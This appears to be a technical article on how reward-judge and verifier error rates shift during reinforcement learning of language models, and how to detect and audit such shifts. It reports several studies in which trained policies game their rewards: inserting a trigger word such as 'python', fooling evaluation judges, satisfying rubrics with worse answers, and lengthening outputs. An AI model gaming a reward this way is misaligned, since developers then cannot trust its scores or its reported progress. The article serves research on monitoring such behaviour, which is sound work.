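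The overconfidence after small changes probably matters more for training, since a policy moves away from its starting point gradually. But random words make a summary worse, whereas training pushes responses towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Pikus and colleagues note that their word changes do not represent all shifts. The damaged text was not selected for high reward, so the experiment can't be used to distinguish between the three cases.

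Later, in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on math and code with a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. They argue that training against a fixed reward model eventually fails because the policy's outputs drift away from the reward model's training data, so their method keeps updating the reward model. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as evidence that a process reward model loses accuracy during reinforcement learning if it stays fixed.

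However, accuracy can also fall when the error rates stay the same. On a calibration set, AceMath-7B-RM, one of the reward models in the survey, accepted 2.0% of incorrect responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In a pure case A, with those error rates unchanged, its accuracy would fall from 87% to 68% as the base rate rose from 0.30 to 0.81. The judge in the running example makes both kinds of error at the same rate, so its accuracy would not change. To tell whether the error rates or only the base rate changed, an experimenter has to report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect responses.

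### Error rates tracked step by step

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, measured both of the verifier's error rates throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can compute, and built verifiers with errors they chose. At each step, the policy generated 256 responses, four per problem, and the researchers calculated the error rates from those responses. They used each problem only once, so the policy could not memorize answers and distort the estimates.

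Gupta and Joshi's results include a version of each case. Some of their verifiers flipped the reward at random for 20% or 50% of the responses in one class. Because the errors were random, both rates stayed constant, as in case A with a flawed judge. Training took longer with these verifiers but mostly reached a similar level, although OLMo3-7B finished lower when the verifier rejected half of the correct answers.

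Another verifier accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the full reward, so the policy had little to learn from, and the policy's true success rate levelled off below that of a run with a perfect verifier. This closely resembles case B. The false-positive rate of the judge in the running example would rise from 0.10 to 0.99 in this way only if accepted responses became about 900 times as common relative to rejected ones. By then, the base rate would have nearly reached its ceiling of 0.79.

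A verifier's true-positive rate can also rise without any change to the verifier, because the policy stops writing the kinds of correct answers that the verifier rejects. One verifier rejected correct answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. When a verifier rejected correct answers in a particular mathematical format, the policy first stopped using that format and then improved almost as if the verifier had been accurate.

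The last group of verifiers accepted every correct answer, plus any response that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy's success rate levelled off at 64.3%. When it was "python", the success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a perfect verifier. Case B cannot explain the "python" result. J was positive at the start because the verifiers accepted every correct answer, and when J is positive, reweighting accepted responses by a single factor can only raise the base rate. The policy had instead learned a way of answering that included the word and usually produced a wrong number, which is case C.

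Egashira and colleagues also found that a run could collapse even when the false-positive rate was very low at the start. A judge's initial error rates are therefore a poor predictor of its later ones. However, the experimenters planted these errors themselves, in an arithmetic task, and made some of them easy to find. The study shows that error rates can change this fast, but not how often they do so with judges that developers actually use.

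### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used ordinary judges to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a judge decided which criteria a response met. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models applied the same rubrics to responses to 300 test prompts. The panel's verdicts were not used in the reward.

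When the judge began to credit a criterion, that credit counted as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Larger Qwen policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern under the weak medical judge.

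The rise from 39% to 65% is in the share of new credits that are wrong, which can grow without a higher false-positive rate if real progress slows down. Suppose that over 25 steps, out of 1,000 criteria, the judge begins to credit 50 that the responses now meet and 32 that they don't, so 39% of the new credits are wrong. If the number of correct new credits later drops to 17 and the number of wrong ones stays at 32, the wrong share rises to 65%, even though the judge is making no more mistakes than before.

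Comparing the two rewards gives better evidence. A judge with fixed error rates shrinks true gains by the factor J, so its average score could not keep rising after the true share of criteria met stopped rising. Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. If we take the panel as the standard, this rules out case A. Under the strong judge, the two rewards moved together.

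The weak judge's runs are harder to assign to case B or case C. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by type and found that the mix hardly changed during training, which suggests that existing mistakes became more common, as in case B. But true quality should not fall in case B, and the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. HealthBench uses different criteria from the training rubrics, so the fall might partly reflect qualities that those rubrics left out.

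The error rates in this study are easy to misread. The paper reports 10.3% false positives, 6.8% false negatives and 82.9% agreement with the panel for the weak medical judge. These add up to 100%, so the first two must be shares of all judgements, not error rates within each class. Correction formulas need the within-class rates, and calculating those requires the base rate. If responses meet about 30% of criteria, which is roughly the share the untrained model met in another part of the study, the false-positive rate is about 15% rather than 10.3%, and the true-positive rate is about 77%.

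A judge's error rates can stay stable without the policy improving. On the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts without them. The panel rated the trained model's responses as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The judge's error rates therefore depend on what the developer counts as the true label. They were stable when measured against the rubric, but many responses that satisfied the rubric were worse answers.

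*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar split in medical answers. As training raised the share of rubric criteria that the answers covered, separate criteria from physicians showed that the answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's. Requiring groups of the same rubric criteria to be met together, with their wording unchanged, reversed a third of that decline.

The reference panel is also a set of classifiers, and its error rates may drift too. In one experiment described in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to fool the stronger judge reserved for evaluation, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human graders, but the trained policies' scores mostly rest on the panel alone. The team also ran each configuration only once.

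### Majority votes as labels

When there is no answer key, developers can treat the policy's most common answer to a problem as the correct one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with about 17,000 math problems. The policy wrote eight responses to each problem, and a response received a reward of 1 if it gave the most common answer. The experimenters used the real answers to calculate reward accuracy, the share of responses whose reward matched what they would have received if graded against the real answer.

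At first, the policy matched or beat one trained on the real answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, the reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark scores fell. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in one run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Tuning could delay the collapse but not prevent it, and even with the most stable settings the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

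The classifier here is a vote among the policy's own responses, so unlike a frozen judge it can change during the run. Reward accuracy can fall sharply even if the majority answer to every problem stays the same. If that answer is right, every response gets the correct reward, but if it is wrong, only responses with a different wrong answer do, because they earn 0. Such responses are common early on, and accuracy falls if they become rarer. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were.

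Training then concentrates the policy on its majority answers, and wrong answers outside the majority disappear. In that run, reward accuracy would have approached 37% even if no majority answer had changed. The vote then accepts nearly every response, right or wrong, so its true-positive and false-positive rates are both close to 1. This is case B applied to each problem separately, and it could explain a fall from 0.80 to 0.48 without any exploit.

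It cannot explain the worst runs. A problem whose majority answer is right produces only correct rewards, so reward accuracy cannot be lower than the share of such problems. Yet reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 200 when Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained, and Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. In those runs, most of the majority answers that had been right must have become wrong.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation. If the policy develops a general bias, such as a preference for a particular value, the votes on every problem reinforce it, whereas a change that affects only one problem is reinforced by that problem alone. In the extreme, the policy gives the same answer to every problem. Removing the shared component of the updates prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse. This is a form of case C in which the exploit is a bias shared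 by all the problems.

The effect of the number of problems fits this account. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, runs of 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. Another run used 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps the majority answer was wrong on all 32, but the policy's scores on two outside benchmarks still improved. A classifier can therefore be wrong on every training prompt while the policy improves elsewhere, at least in a small run.

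Reward accuracy recovered in another experiment from the same paper, in which the policy checked its own solutions to an arithmetic puzzle that is much easier to check than to solve. Accuracy dropped around step 200, then rose and settled above 0.5, while the true success rate kept rising. An audit at step 200 alone would have made the run look worse than it was.

The set of problems a model can solve may change even when the base rate is steady. Gupta and Joshi describe majority-vote runs on three models in which the average success rate stayed flat or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. The correct responses at the end came from a narrower set of problems, so a judge that is better on some problems than others would have a different true-positive rate than at the start.

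### Stronger models and subtler mistakes

A judge's error rates can also change when its verdicts have no influence on the policy. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve the same problems and then judge each other's solutions without seeing the right answers. On math problems, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B (its false-positive rate) and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the stronger model's problems were not simply harder.

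Even if the judge accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, the judge's J on that model's solutions would be only 0.17. The judge's acceptance would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by at most 1.2, compared with at most 3.1 for solutions by Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of mistake. Weaker models contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while a stronger model's wrong solutions are more often consistent throughout. If a policy changes in the same way during training, the judge's false-positive rate will rise even when a perfect verifier supplies the reward. Case A assumes that the proportions of different kinds of wrong responses stay fixed, but real training can teach the policy to avoid obvious errors first.

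Missing such a change can cause a large error in the estimated share of correct solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions throughout, and the base rate reaches 0.81 while the false-positive rate goes from 0.32 to 0.83. The judge will accept 93% of solutions. A developer who still assumes a false-positive rate of 0.32 would conclude that 96% are correct, which is 15 points too high.

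The true-positive rate depended more on the problem than on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges in this study rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. On the same problems, judges accepted correct solutions from stronger models slightly more often than those from weaker models. This works against the drop in the pooled true-positive rate that occurs when a model solves more hard problems.

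No one trained a policy in this study, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B probably differ more than a policy does between the start and end of a typical run. The judge and the stronger model also come from the same family, which may have made the judge more lenient, although the trend held for nearly all the judges. Gupta and Joshi treat the result as a reason to expect drift during training, but they say it is still a hypothesis that drift occurs in verifiers that compare responses with a reference answer.

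Safety judges also perform differently on different models' outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on the outputs of four open models under several kinds of attack. On average, the judges did little better than chance. The sample included only outputs that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out plain refusals, so the judges would probably be more accurate on the outputs of an ordinary training run.

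### When the change appears

Some of the studies in the survey by Gupta and Joshi report roughly when the reward stopped tracking true performance:

| Source of the reward | What happened | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen scorer of the policy's confidence | The policy exploited it | About 100 |
| Pass/fail judge on math problems | 5 of 10 runs collapsed | Mostly within 170 |
| Program that checks logic puzzles | Reward and true performance drifted apart | About 250 |
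| Fine-tuned judge on math problems | Reward and true performance drifted apart | About 450 |
| Judges with eight planted biases | The policy exploited six of them | 68 to 478 |
| Incomplete unit tests for code | False positives did not increase | None in 800 |

These step counts are not directly comparable, because a step can involve from a few dozen to thousands of responses. Still, most of these changes began within a few hundred steps, about the length of the 300-step runs with the commercial judge Jev. Measuring the error rates only before and after such a run could miss when they changed. Half of the runs with the pass/fail judge did not collapse, so one run also does not reliably predict another with the same judge.

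The unit tests in the last row are an exception. They accepted some wrong programs, which added 8.37 points to the training reward but only 0.20 to performance on held-out problems. Yet the share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps, and they did not make the policy worse. A classifier's error rates therefore need not rise, even when its errors are systematic and the training loop rewards them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the most important factor is whether the policy can find and reproduce an error, and that a policy may be too weak to produce the trigger at all.

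An updated classifier is not necessarily safer than a frozen one. The confidence scorer in the first row did not collapse during a 150-step run when it changed with the policy, but similar scorers collapsed in longer runs in other experiments. Updating such a scorer still leaves it without outside information about which responses are right.

### How far the evidence reaches

These findings come from a narrow range of experiments. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Several main results rest on a single run or on one combination of policy and judge. Researchers have audited verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks with tools, but have not yet run training studies with these verifiers.

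The reliance on Qwen matters because model families behave differently. Under majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps, while a Qwen model trained on another model's reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 for the whole run. In a different experiment, Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting the verifier even after the experimenters trained it on examples of cheating, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Results from one family therefore give little indication of whether another will do better or worse.

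Qwen models can also improve when the reward carries no information. Random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, but one suggestion is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A rising base rate in such a run is weak evidence that the classifier still works.

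Nearly all of this work concerns error rates, and much less concerns the base rate. The methods in the survey that correct a noisy reward also start by estimating error rates. One estimates them from a labelled sample, and another estimates the false-negative rate during the run by sending about 10% of the verifier's rejections to a second, small verifier. Gupta and Joshi list measuring verifier error on the policy's own outputs during training as an open problem.

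## Detecting a shift from unlabelled outputs

Labels for the policy's outputs are expensive, but the classifier's verdicts on them cost almost nothing, so a developer can compare these verdicts with the ones the classifier gave before training. This comparison can show whether something has changed without any new labels, but finding out what has changed is much harder.

### Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts

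The developer first sets aside a reference set of prompts that the policy never trains on. Before the run, the starting model answers each prompt, and the developer stores the responses with the classifier's verdicts and scores. At each checkpoint, the current policy answers the same prompts with the same sampling settings, the same classifier scores the answers, and the developer compares the two sets of scores.

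Training batches are a poor substitute because their prompts change. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on an open-weight reasoning model, describes a run that began with tasks checked by rules, gradually mixed in more general ones, and later dropped problems the model solved easily. In such a run, the acceptance rate on training batches could fall even if the policy improved on every prompt.

The classifier has to stay the same too. A judge accessed through another company's API may change without notice, but rescoring some stored responses would reveal this. With a reward model, the developer should store raw scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends centering rewards (subtracting the current policy's average reward) to stabilize training. Centered scores average zero at every checkpoint, so they would hide a general rise in reward.

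### Black-box shift detection

Lipton and colleagues call this kind of comparison black-box shift detection, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. For a pass/fail judge with fixed error rates, the earlier formula for the acceptance rate $a$ simplifies to

$$a = \mathrm{FPR} + J\pi.$$

Unless $J$ is zero, each base rate gives a different acceptance rate, so the acceptance rate changes exactly when the base rate does. Lipton and colleagues prove the same for any number of classes, provided that label shift holds, the calibration set includes every class that now occurs, and the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible exactly when $J$ is not zero. With three, it is not invertible if the judge treats partly correct answers exactly like wrong ones, and the judge's verdicts then cannot reveal a change from one to the other.

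$J$ also determines how many responses the developer needs. The judge in the running example, with a $J$ of 0.8, turns a 7.5-point rise in the base rate into a 6-point rise in acceptances. A judge with a $J$ of 0.17 would turn it into a 1.3-point rise, and the developer would need roughly 22 times as many responses to detect the shift as reliably.

If the label shift assumption doesn't hold, a change in the distribution of the same classifier's verdicts still means that the responses must have changed in some way. But an unchanged distribution no longer implies that the base rate is unchanged.

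### Choosing a test

Suppose the judge accepted 340 of 1,000 responses before training and accepts 400 of 1,000 now. The two-proportion test divides the difference by its standard error, using the pooled acceptance rate of 0.37:

$$z = \frac{0.40 - 0.34}{\sqrt{0.37 \times 0.63 \times \left(\frac{1}{1000} + \frac{1}{1000}\right)}} = 2.8.$$

If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 0.5% of the time.

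Pearson's chi-square test compares each count with the count expected if both samples had the same distribution, and sums (observed − expected)²/expected over all the counts. For a pass/fail judge, it is equivalent to the z-test, and the statistic is $z^2$, or 7.7. The chi-square test is more useful for graded judges. If a judge that scores from 0 to 4 starts giving fewer 3s and correspondingly more 4s, the share of responses scoring at least 3 stays the same, but a chi-square test on all five grades can detect the change.

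For continuous scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test considers every possible cutoff and finds the one where the shares of old and new responses scoring below it differ most. It can detect a rise in the scores of accepted responses from 0.80 to 0.95, which a test on verdicts would miss. Because it considers every cutoff, it is less sensitive at any particular one. With 1,000 responses on each side, the largest gap must be about 0.061 to be significant at the 5% level, so the KS test would just miss a 6-point gap at the judge's threshold if the gaps at other cutoffs were no larger.

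Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works when each response has several scores, or an embedding (a list of numbers representing the text). It relies on a kernel $k$, which measures how similar two responses are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(\text{old},\text{old})} + \overline{k(\text{new},\text{new})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{old},\text{new})},$$

where the bars are averages over pairs. If nothing has changed, old responses are as similar to new ones as to each other, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large a value could arise by chance, the developer shuffles the "old" and "new" tags many times and recalculates. MMD can detect changes in how scores vary together, but on embeddings it will also react to a harmless change of style.

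### What detection experiments have found

Lipton and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits. They removed some of the images of one digit from one of the two samples being compared, then applied a KS test to a small neural network's predictions. The test raised false alarms at the intended rate and detected the shift nearly as reliably as a test that used the true labels. It did better than a kernel test on the images themselves, and it improved as the network received more training.

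Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried ten kinds of shift on digits and small photographs. This table shows the share of shifts that each method detected at a 5% significance level, by the number of new images:

| Method | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on class probabilities | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Chi-square test on predicted labels | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
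| KS tests on raw pixels | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| KS tests on class probabilities, removal of one class only | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Probabilities did better than labels overall, probably because most of the shifts distorted the images, which can change a classifier's probabilities without changing its top choice. The only pure label shift, in the last row, was among the hardest to detect. With ten classes, removing one class entirely affects only about a tenth of the data.

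A detected shift may also be harmless. The tests found one between the standard training and test images of the digit data, which researchers had assumed were split at random. The sixes in the training images leaned slightly to the right, but this did not harm the classifier.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested language models as classifiers. Two Qwen3 models chose among listed options and gave each option a probability. Every test stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 that were partly or wholly from a shifted source. For class-prior shift, which is another name for label shift, the experimenters made the mix of topics in a set of news articles very uneven, with imbalance ratios of 10 and 100. For domain shift, they switched to different tasks. The table gives the percentage of fully shifted streams that set off each detector, for the smaller model and then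 the larger one:

| Detector | Class-prior shift | Domain shift | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square on predicted labels | 95, 99 | 97, 94 | 6, 10 |
| Running total of changes in confidence | 0, 0 | 98, 97 | 2, 5 |
| Running total of changes in embedding distance | 0, 0 | 97, 98 | 6, 5 |
| KS test on predicted risk of error | 0, 0 | 97, 99 | 3, 7 |

Only the chi-square test detected the class-prior shifts, after about 36 items on average. The other tests failed because they did not track which option the model chose. A judge is equally confident when it is 95% sure a response is good and when it is 95% sure the response is bad, so average confidence can stay unchanged when the mix of good and bad responses shifts. A developer should therefore monitor the probability of acceptance rather than the judge's confidence.

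The chi-square test detected domain shift as often as label shift, so its alarm is not evidence of label shift in particular. Its false-alarm rates were above the 5% target, but each comes from only 50 streams. The 10% rate represents five streams and could be due to chance. The class-prior shifts were much larger and more sudden than most changes in training. The detector tested 50 items at a time, and an acceptance rate measured on 50 responses has a standard error of almost 7 points, which is too large to reveal a 6-point rise.

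### Several responses to the same prompt

The calculation that gave $z = 2.8$ treats the 1,000 responses as independent. But responses to the same prompt tend to get the same verdict, because some prompts are easier than others. If there are $m$ responses per prompt and the correlation between two verdicts on the same prompt is $\rho$, the variance of the acceptance rate increases by a factor of

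$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With eight responses per prompt and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the factor is 4.5, so the 1,000 responses carry as much information as 222 independent ones. The standard error of the difference rises from 2.2 points to 4.6, and $z$ falls from 2.8 to 1.3. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five.

This calculation is right if the old and new responses come from different prompts. If they come from the same 125 prompts, most of the variation in difficulty cancels out, because each prompt is compared with itself. When no prompt's acceptance rate has changed, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, so the same 6-point rise gives a $z$ of 3.9. The smaller standard error is the main statistical reason for keeping a fixed reference set.

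A $z$ of 3.9 applies only to those 125 prompts. Training may help on some prompts and hurt on others, so a developer who wants to generalize to similar prompts should calculate the change for each prompt and divide the average by its standard error. In a shuffling test such as MMD, the developer should swap the "old" and "new" tags for all of a prompt's responses together.

Clustering also makes the training curve noisier. A training step with 32 prompts and eight responses to each has 256 responses, but if responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the acceptance rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

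### Testing at every checkpoint

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, but a developer who tests every ten steps of a 300-step run carries out 30. If the tests were independent and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. The true figure is lower because every test uses the same calibration sample, but still far above 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrate the problem with simulated coin flips. They took an ordinary confidence bound with a 10% error rate and rechecked it as the data came in. The share of sequences in which the bound had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

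A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests. With 30 tests, $z$ has to exceed 3.1, so a $z$ of 2.8 would no longer raise an alarm. But the correction doesn't account for the overlap between tests, which makes it too strict and delays real alarms.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence instead. This is a series of bounds that, with a chosen probability, are all correct at once, however often anyone looks. Their procedure has three steps:

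1. Use the labelled calibration set to calculate an upper bound $U$ on the classifier's error rate.
2. As labelled responses from the current policy arrive, keep updating a lower bound $L_t$ on the new error rate.
3. Raise an alarm if $L_t > U + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest increase the developer will tolerate.

If the error rate never rises by more than $\varepsilon$, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift. This version needs true labels, but they can arrive late or in batches.

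The same bounds work without labels if the developer tracks the acceptance rate instead of the error rate, counting each prompt's average as one observation. An alarm then means only that the acceptance rate has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, which may or may not be harmful.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, try to detect harm itself by training a second model to predict where the first makes large errors. They raise an alarm when the share of inputs it flags grows too much. The second model need not be very accurate. In tests on tabular data such as house prices, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet it still found between 40% and 90% of the large ones. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if wrongly flagged inputs do not become more common. For a training run, missed alarms are probably the greater danger,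 because the second model learns from errors in the calibration set, and nothing trains it to flag an exploit that the policy discovers later.

*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) combines small labelled batches with predictions on many unlabelled examples. An imaginary gambler bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the game is fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20, so the test raises an alarm when that happens. Interpreting the alarm requires one of two assumptions, neither of which is safe in a training run. If the responses within each class are distributed as before, the alarm means that the base rate has changed. If the overall distribution of responses is the same, it means that the labelling rule has changed.

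Some sequential methods handle gradual change poorly. The confidence sequence tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which understates a late rise. If the error rate is 10% for 20 checkpoints and 20% for the next 20, the average is 15%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a method for finding the point of change, with a shorter expected delay when the harm is greater. Podkopaev and Ramdas also simulated a method that checks only whether the data still seem to come from one unchanging source, and it reliably detected sharp changes but not slow ones. Such methods can also lose evidence of a shift as the new distribution becomes the norm. Since training usually changes a policy gradually, each checkpoint should be compared with the calibration period rather than with the previous checkpoint.

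### What an alarm leaves open

A successful run raises the base rate, so the acceptance rate will almost always change. By the time the acceptance rate has risen from 0.34 to 0.75, $z$ is about 18 even before any correction, and the change is obvious without a test.

Testing whether the rate has moved far enough to matter is more useful than testing for any change. Suppose the developer wants the share of accepted responses that are acceptable, 79% at the start, to stay between 75% and 83%. If the judge's error rates are fixed, this corresponds to a base rate between 0.25 and 0.35 and an acceptance rate between 0.30 and 0.38. An alarm triggered by an acceptance rate outside that range would mean the old figures are out of date. Testing for any change makes more sense for quantities that training should not affect, such as the refusal rate on harmless questions during a run on math problems.

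An alarm also cannot distinguish improvement from exploitation. Each of these combinations produces the 400 acceptances in the example:

| What happened | Base rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 0.375 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| All accepted responses became more common by the same factor | 0.345 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Only false positives increased | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
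| False positives increased and quality fell | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

A larger sample would not help, because all four rows predict the same acceptance rate.

An unchanged acceptance rate can be just as misleading. If the base rate falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while the false-positive rate doubles to 0.20, the judge still accepts 34% of responses. A KS test might detect this if the new false positives score differently from the good responses they replace. Gains on easy prompts can also cancel losses on hard ones. The developer could discover this by comparing each type of prompt separately.

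Rabanser and colleagues warn that their methods do not defend against an adversary, who could change the inputs without changing the classifier's outputs. They think such changes are very unlikely to arise by accident, but a training loop rewards bad responses that the judge scores like good ones.

### Other signals

A second judge with the same error rates, independent mistakes and no part in the reward can help to distinguish between the rows of that table. Under label shift, its acceptance rate would also rise from 34% to 40%. If the only increase were in false positives specific to the first judge, the second judge's rate would stay at 34%. More generally, when both judges' error rates are fixed, their pair of acceptance rates moves along a straight line as the base rate changes, so a pair clearly off the line rules out pure label shift. A pair on the line is weaker evidence for label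 shift, because the same exploit may fool both judges.

Lipton and colleagues suggest another check that needs no new labels. The developer assumes label shift, estimates the new base rate, reweights the labelled calibration responses to match it, and uses a kernel test to compare them with the new responses. If the remaining difference is no larger than sampling error, label shift is a reasonable approximation, at least for the features in the comparison. A policy that has changed only its style could fail this check even if the judge's error rates have not changed.

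By Pinsker's inequality, no category of response can have changed in frequency by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence from the reference policy. A divergence of 0.005 allows a change of at most 5 percentage points. But the formula applies to the divergence for whole responses, and training code often reports it per token. A divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.5 over 500 tokens, which allows a change of up to 50 percentage points. The bound can therefore rule out a large shift very early in a run, but usually not later.

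Response length is worth recording because many reward models favor long answers. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between length and reward in 4,000 responses from a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Format is also worth recording. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy can suffer when the subject, the difficulty or the format of the reasoning changes. Programs can count headings, lists and code blocks with very little compute.

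The MiniMax-M1 team monitored output length throughout reinforcement learning because their generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgments, gave longer answers higher scores whatever the quality of the reasoning. They had tried to remove this bias in advance with more varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the model's architecture, but these measures often failed once reinforcement learning began. When monitoring showed that the policy was lengthening its outputs to raise its reward without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning, they recalibrated the reward model immediately. They also clipped and normalized rewards to weaken the effect of extreme scores.

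The developers could not have relied on length alone as a warning, because they were deliberately raising the limit on the model's reasoning from 40,000 tokens to 80,000. They had to compare length with task success, which they could check with rules on many of their problems. Without such a check, a developer can compare acceptance rates among responses of similar length. If acceptances rise from 34% to 40% overall but not within any length band, the whole rise comes from longer responses, and the developer needs labels to determine whether those responses are better.

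## Auditing with fresh labels to find out what moved

A rise in the acceptance rate from 0.34 to 0.75 could come from label shift (case A), selection on the judge's own verdicts (case B) or exploitable false positives (case C). The developer cannot tell these apart from the acceptance rate alone and needs an audit sample, a small set of freshly labelled outputs from the current policy.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

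1. Generate responses from the current policy on the reference prompts, one per prompt, and run the judge on all of them.
2. Sort the responses by verdict, and pick a fixed number at random from each group.
3. Mix in some responses from the calibration set, shuffle everything, and have annotators label it under the original rubric. Hide the verdict, the score and the checkpoint, because annotators who can see a verdict may drift towards it.
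4. Weight each new label by the number of responses it stands for.
5. Compare the results with the calibration set.

Suppose the judge in the running example accepts 7,500 of 10,000 responses, and annotators label 200 accepted and 200 rejected ones. Each label on an accepted response stands for 37.5 responses, and each label on a rejected one for 12.5. These are typical results for case A and case B:

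| | Calibration set | Audit in case A | Audit in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted responses that are acceptable | 79% | 195 of 200 (98%) | 159 of 200 (80%) |
| Rejected responses that are acceptable | 5% | 64 of 200 (32%) | 9 of 200 (5%) |
| True-positive rate, after weighting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| False-positive rate, after weighting | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Base rate, after weighting | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

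Without the weights, the case A audit would give a true-positive rate of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 0.04, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the judge had become stricter.

### The decision table

The first two rows of that table are what doctors call predictive values, the probabilities of the label given the verdict. The next two are the judge's error rates. Which of them have changed determines what the developer should do:

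| Error rates | Predictive values | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Nothing that affects the judge has changed | Keep the calibration |
| Same | Changed | Label shift, as in case A | Correct for the new base rate |
| Changed | Same | Selection on the judge's verdict, as in case B | Average the calibrated scores |
| Changed | Changed | Exploits, subtler mistakes or a new mix of prompts | Relabel and retrain |

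To average the calibrated scores, the developer gives each accepted response its old probability of 0.79 and each rejected one 0.05. The average over the 10,000 responses is 0.61, which is the correct base rate in case B but would be 20 percentage points too low in case A.

Before retraining, the developer should repeat the comparison within each type of prompt. If the error rates are stable within each type, as in the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, they can correct for label shift in each type separately.

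Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, turn this comparison into formal tests. Their method, DetectShift, measures each part of a change by its KL divergence from the old distribution. The total divergence splits in two ways:

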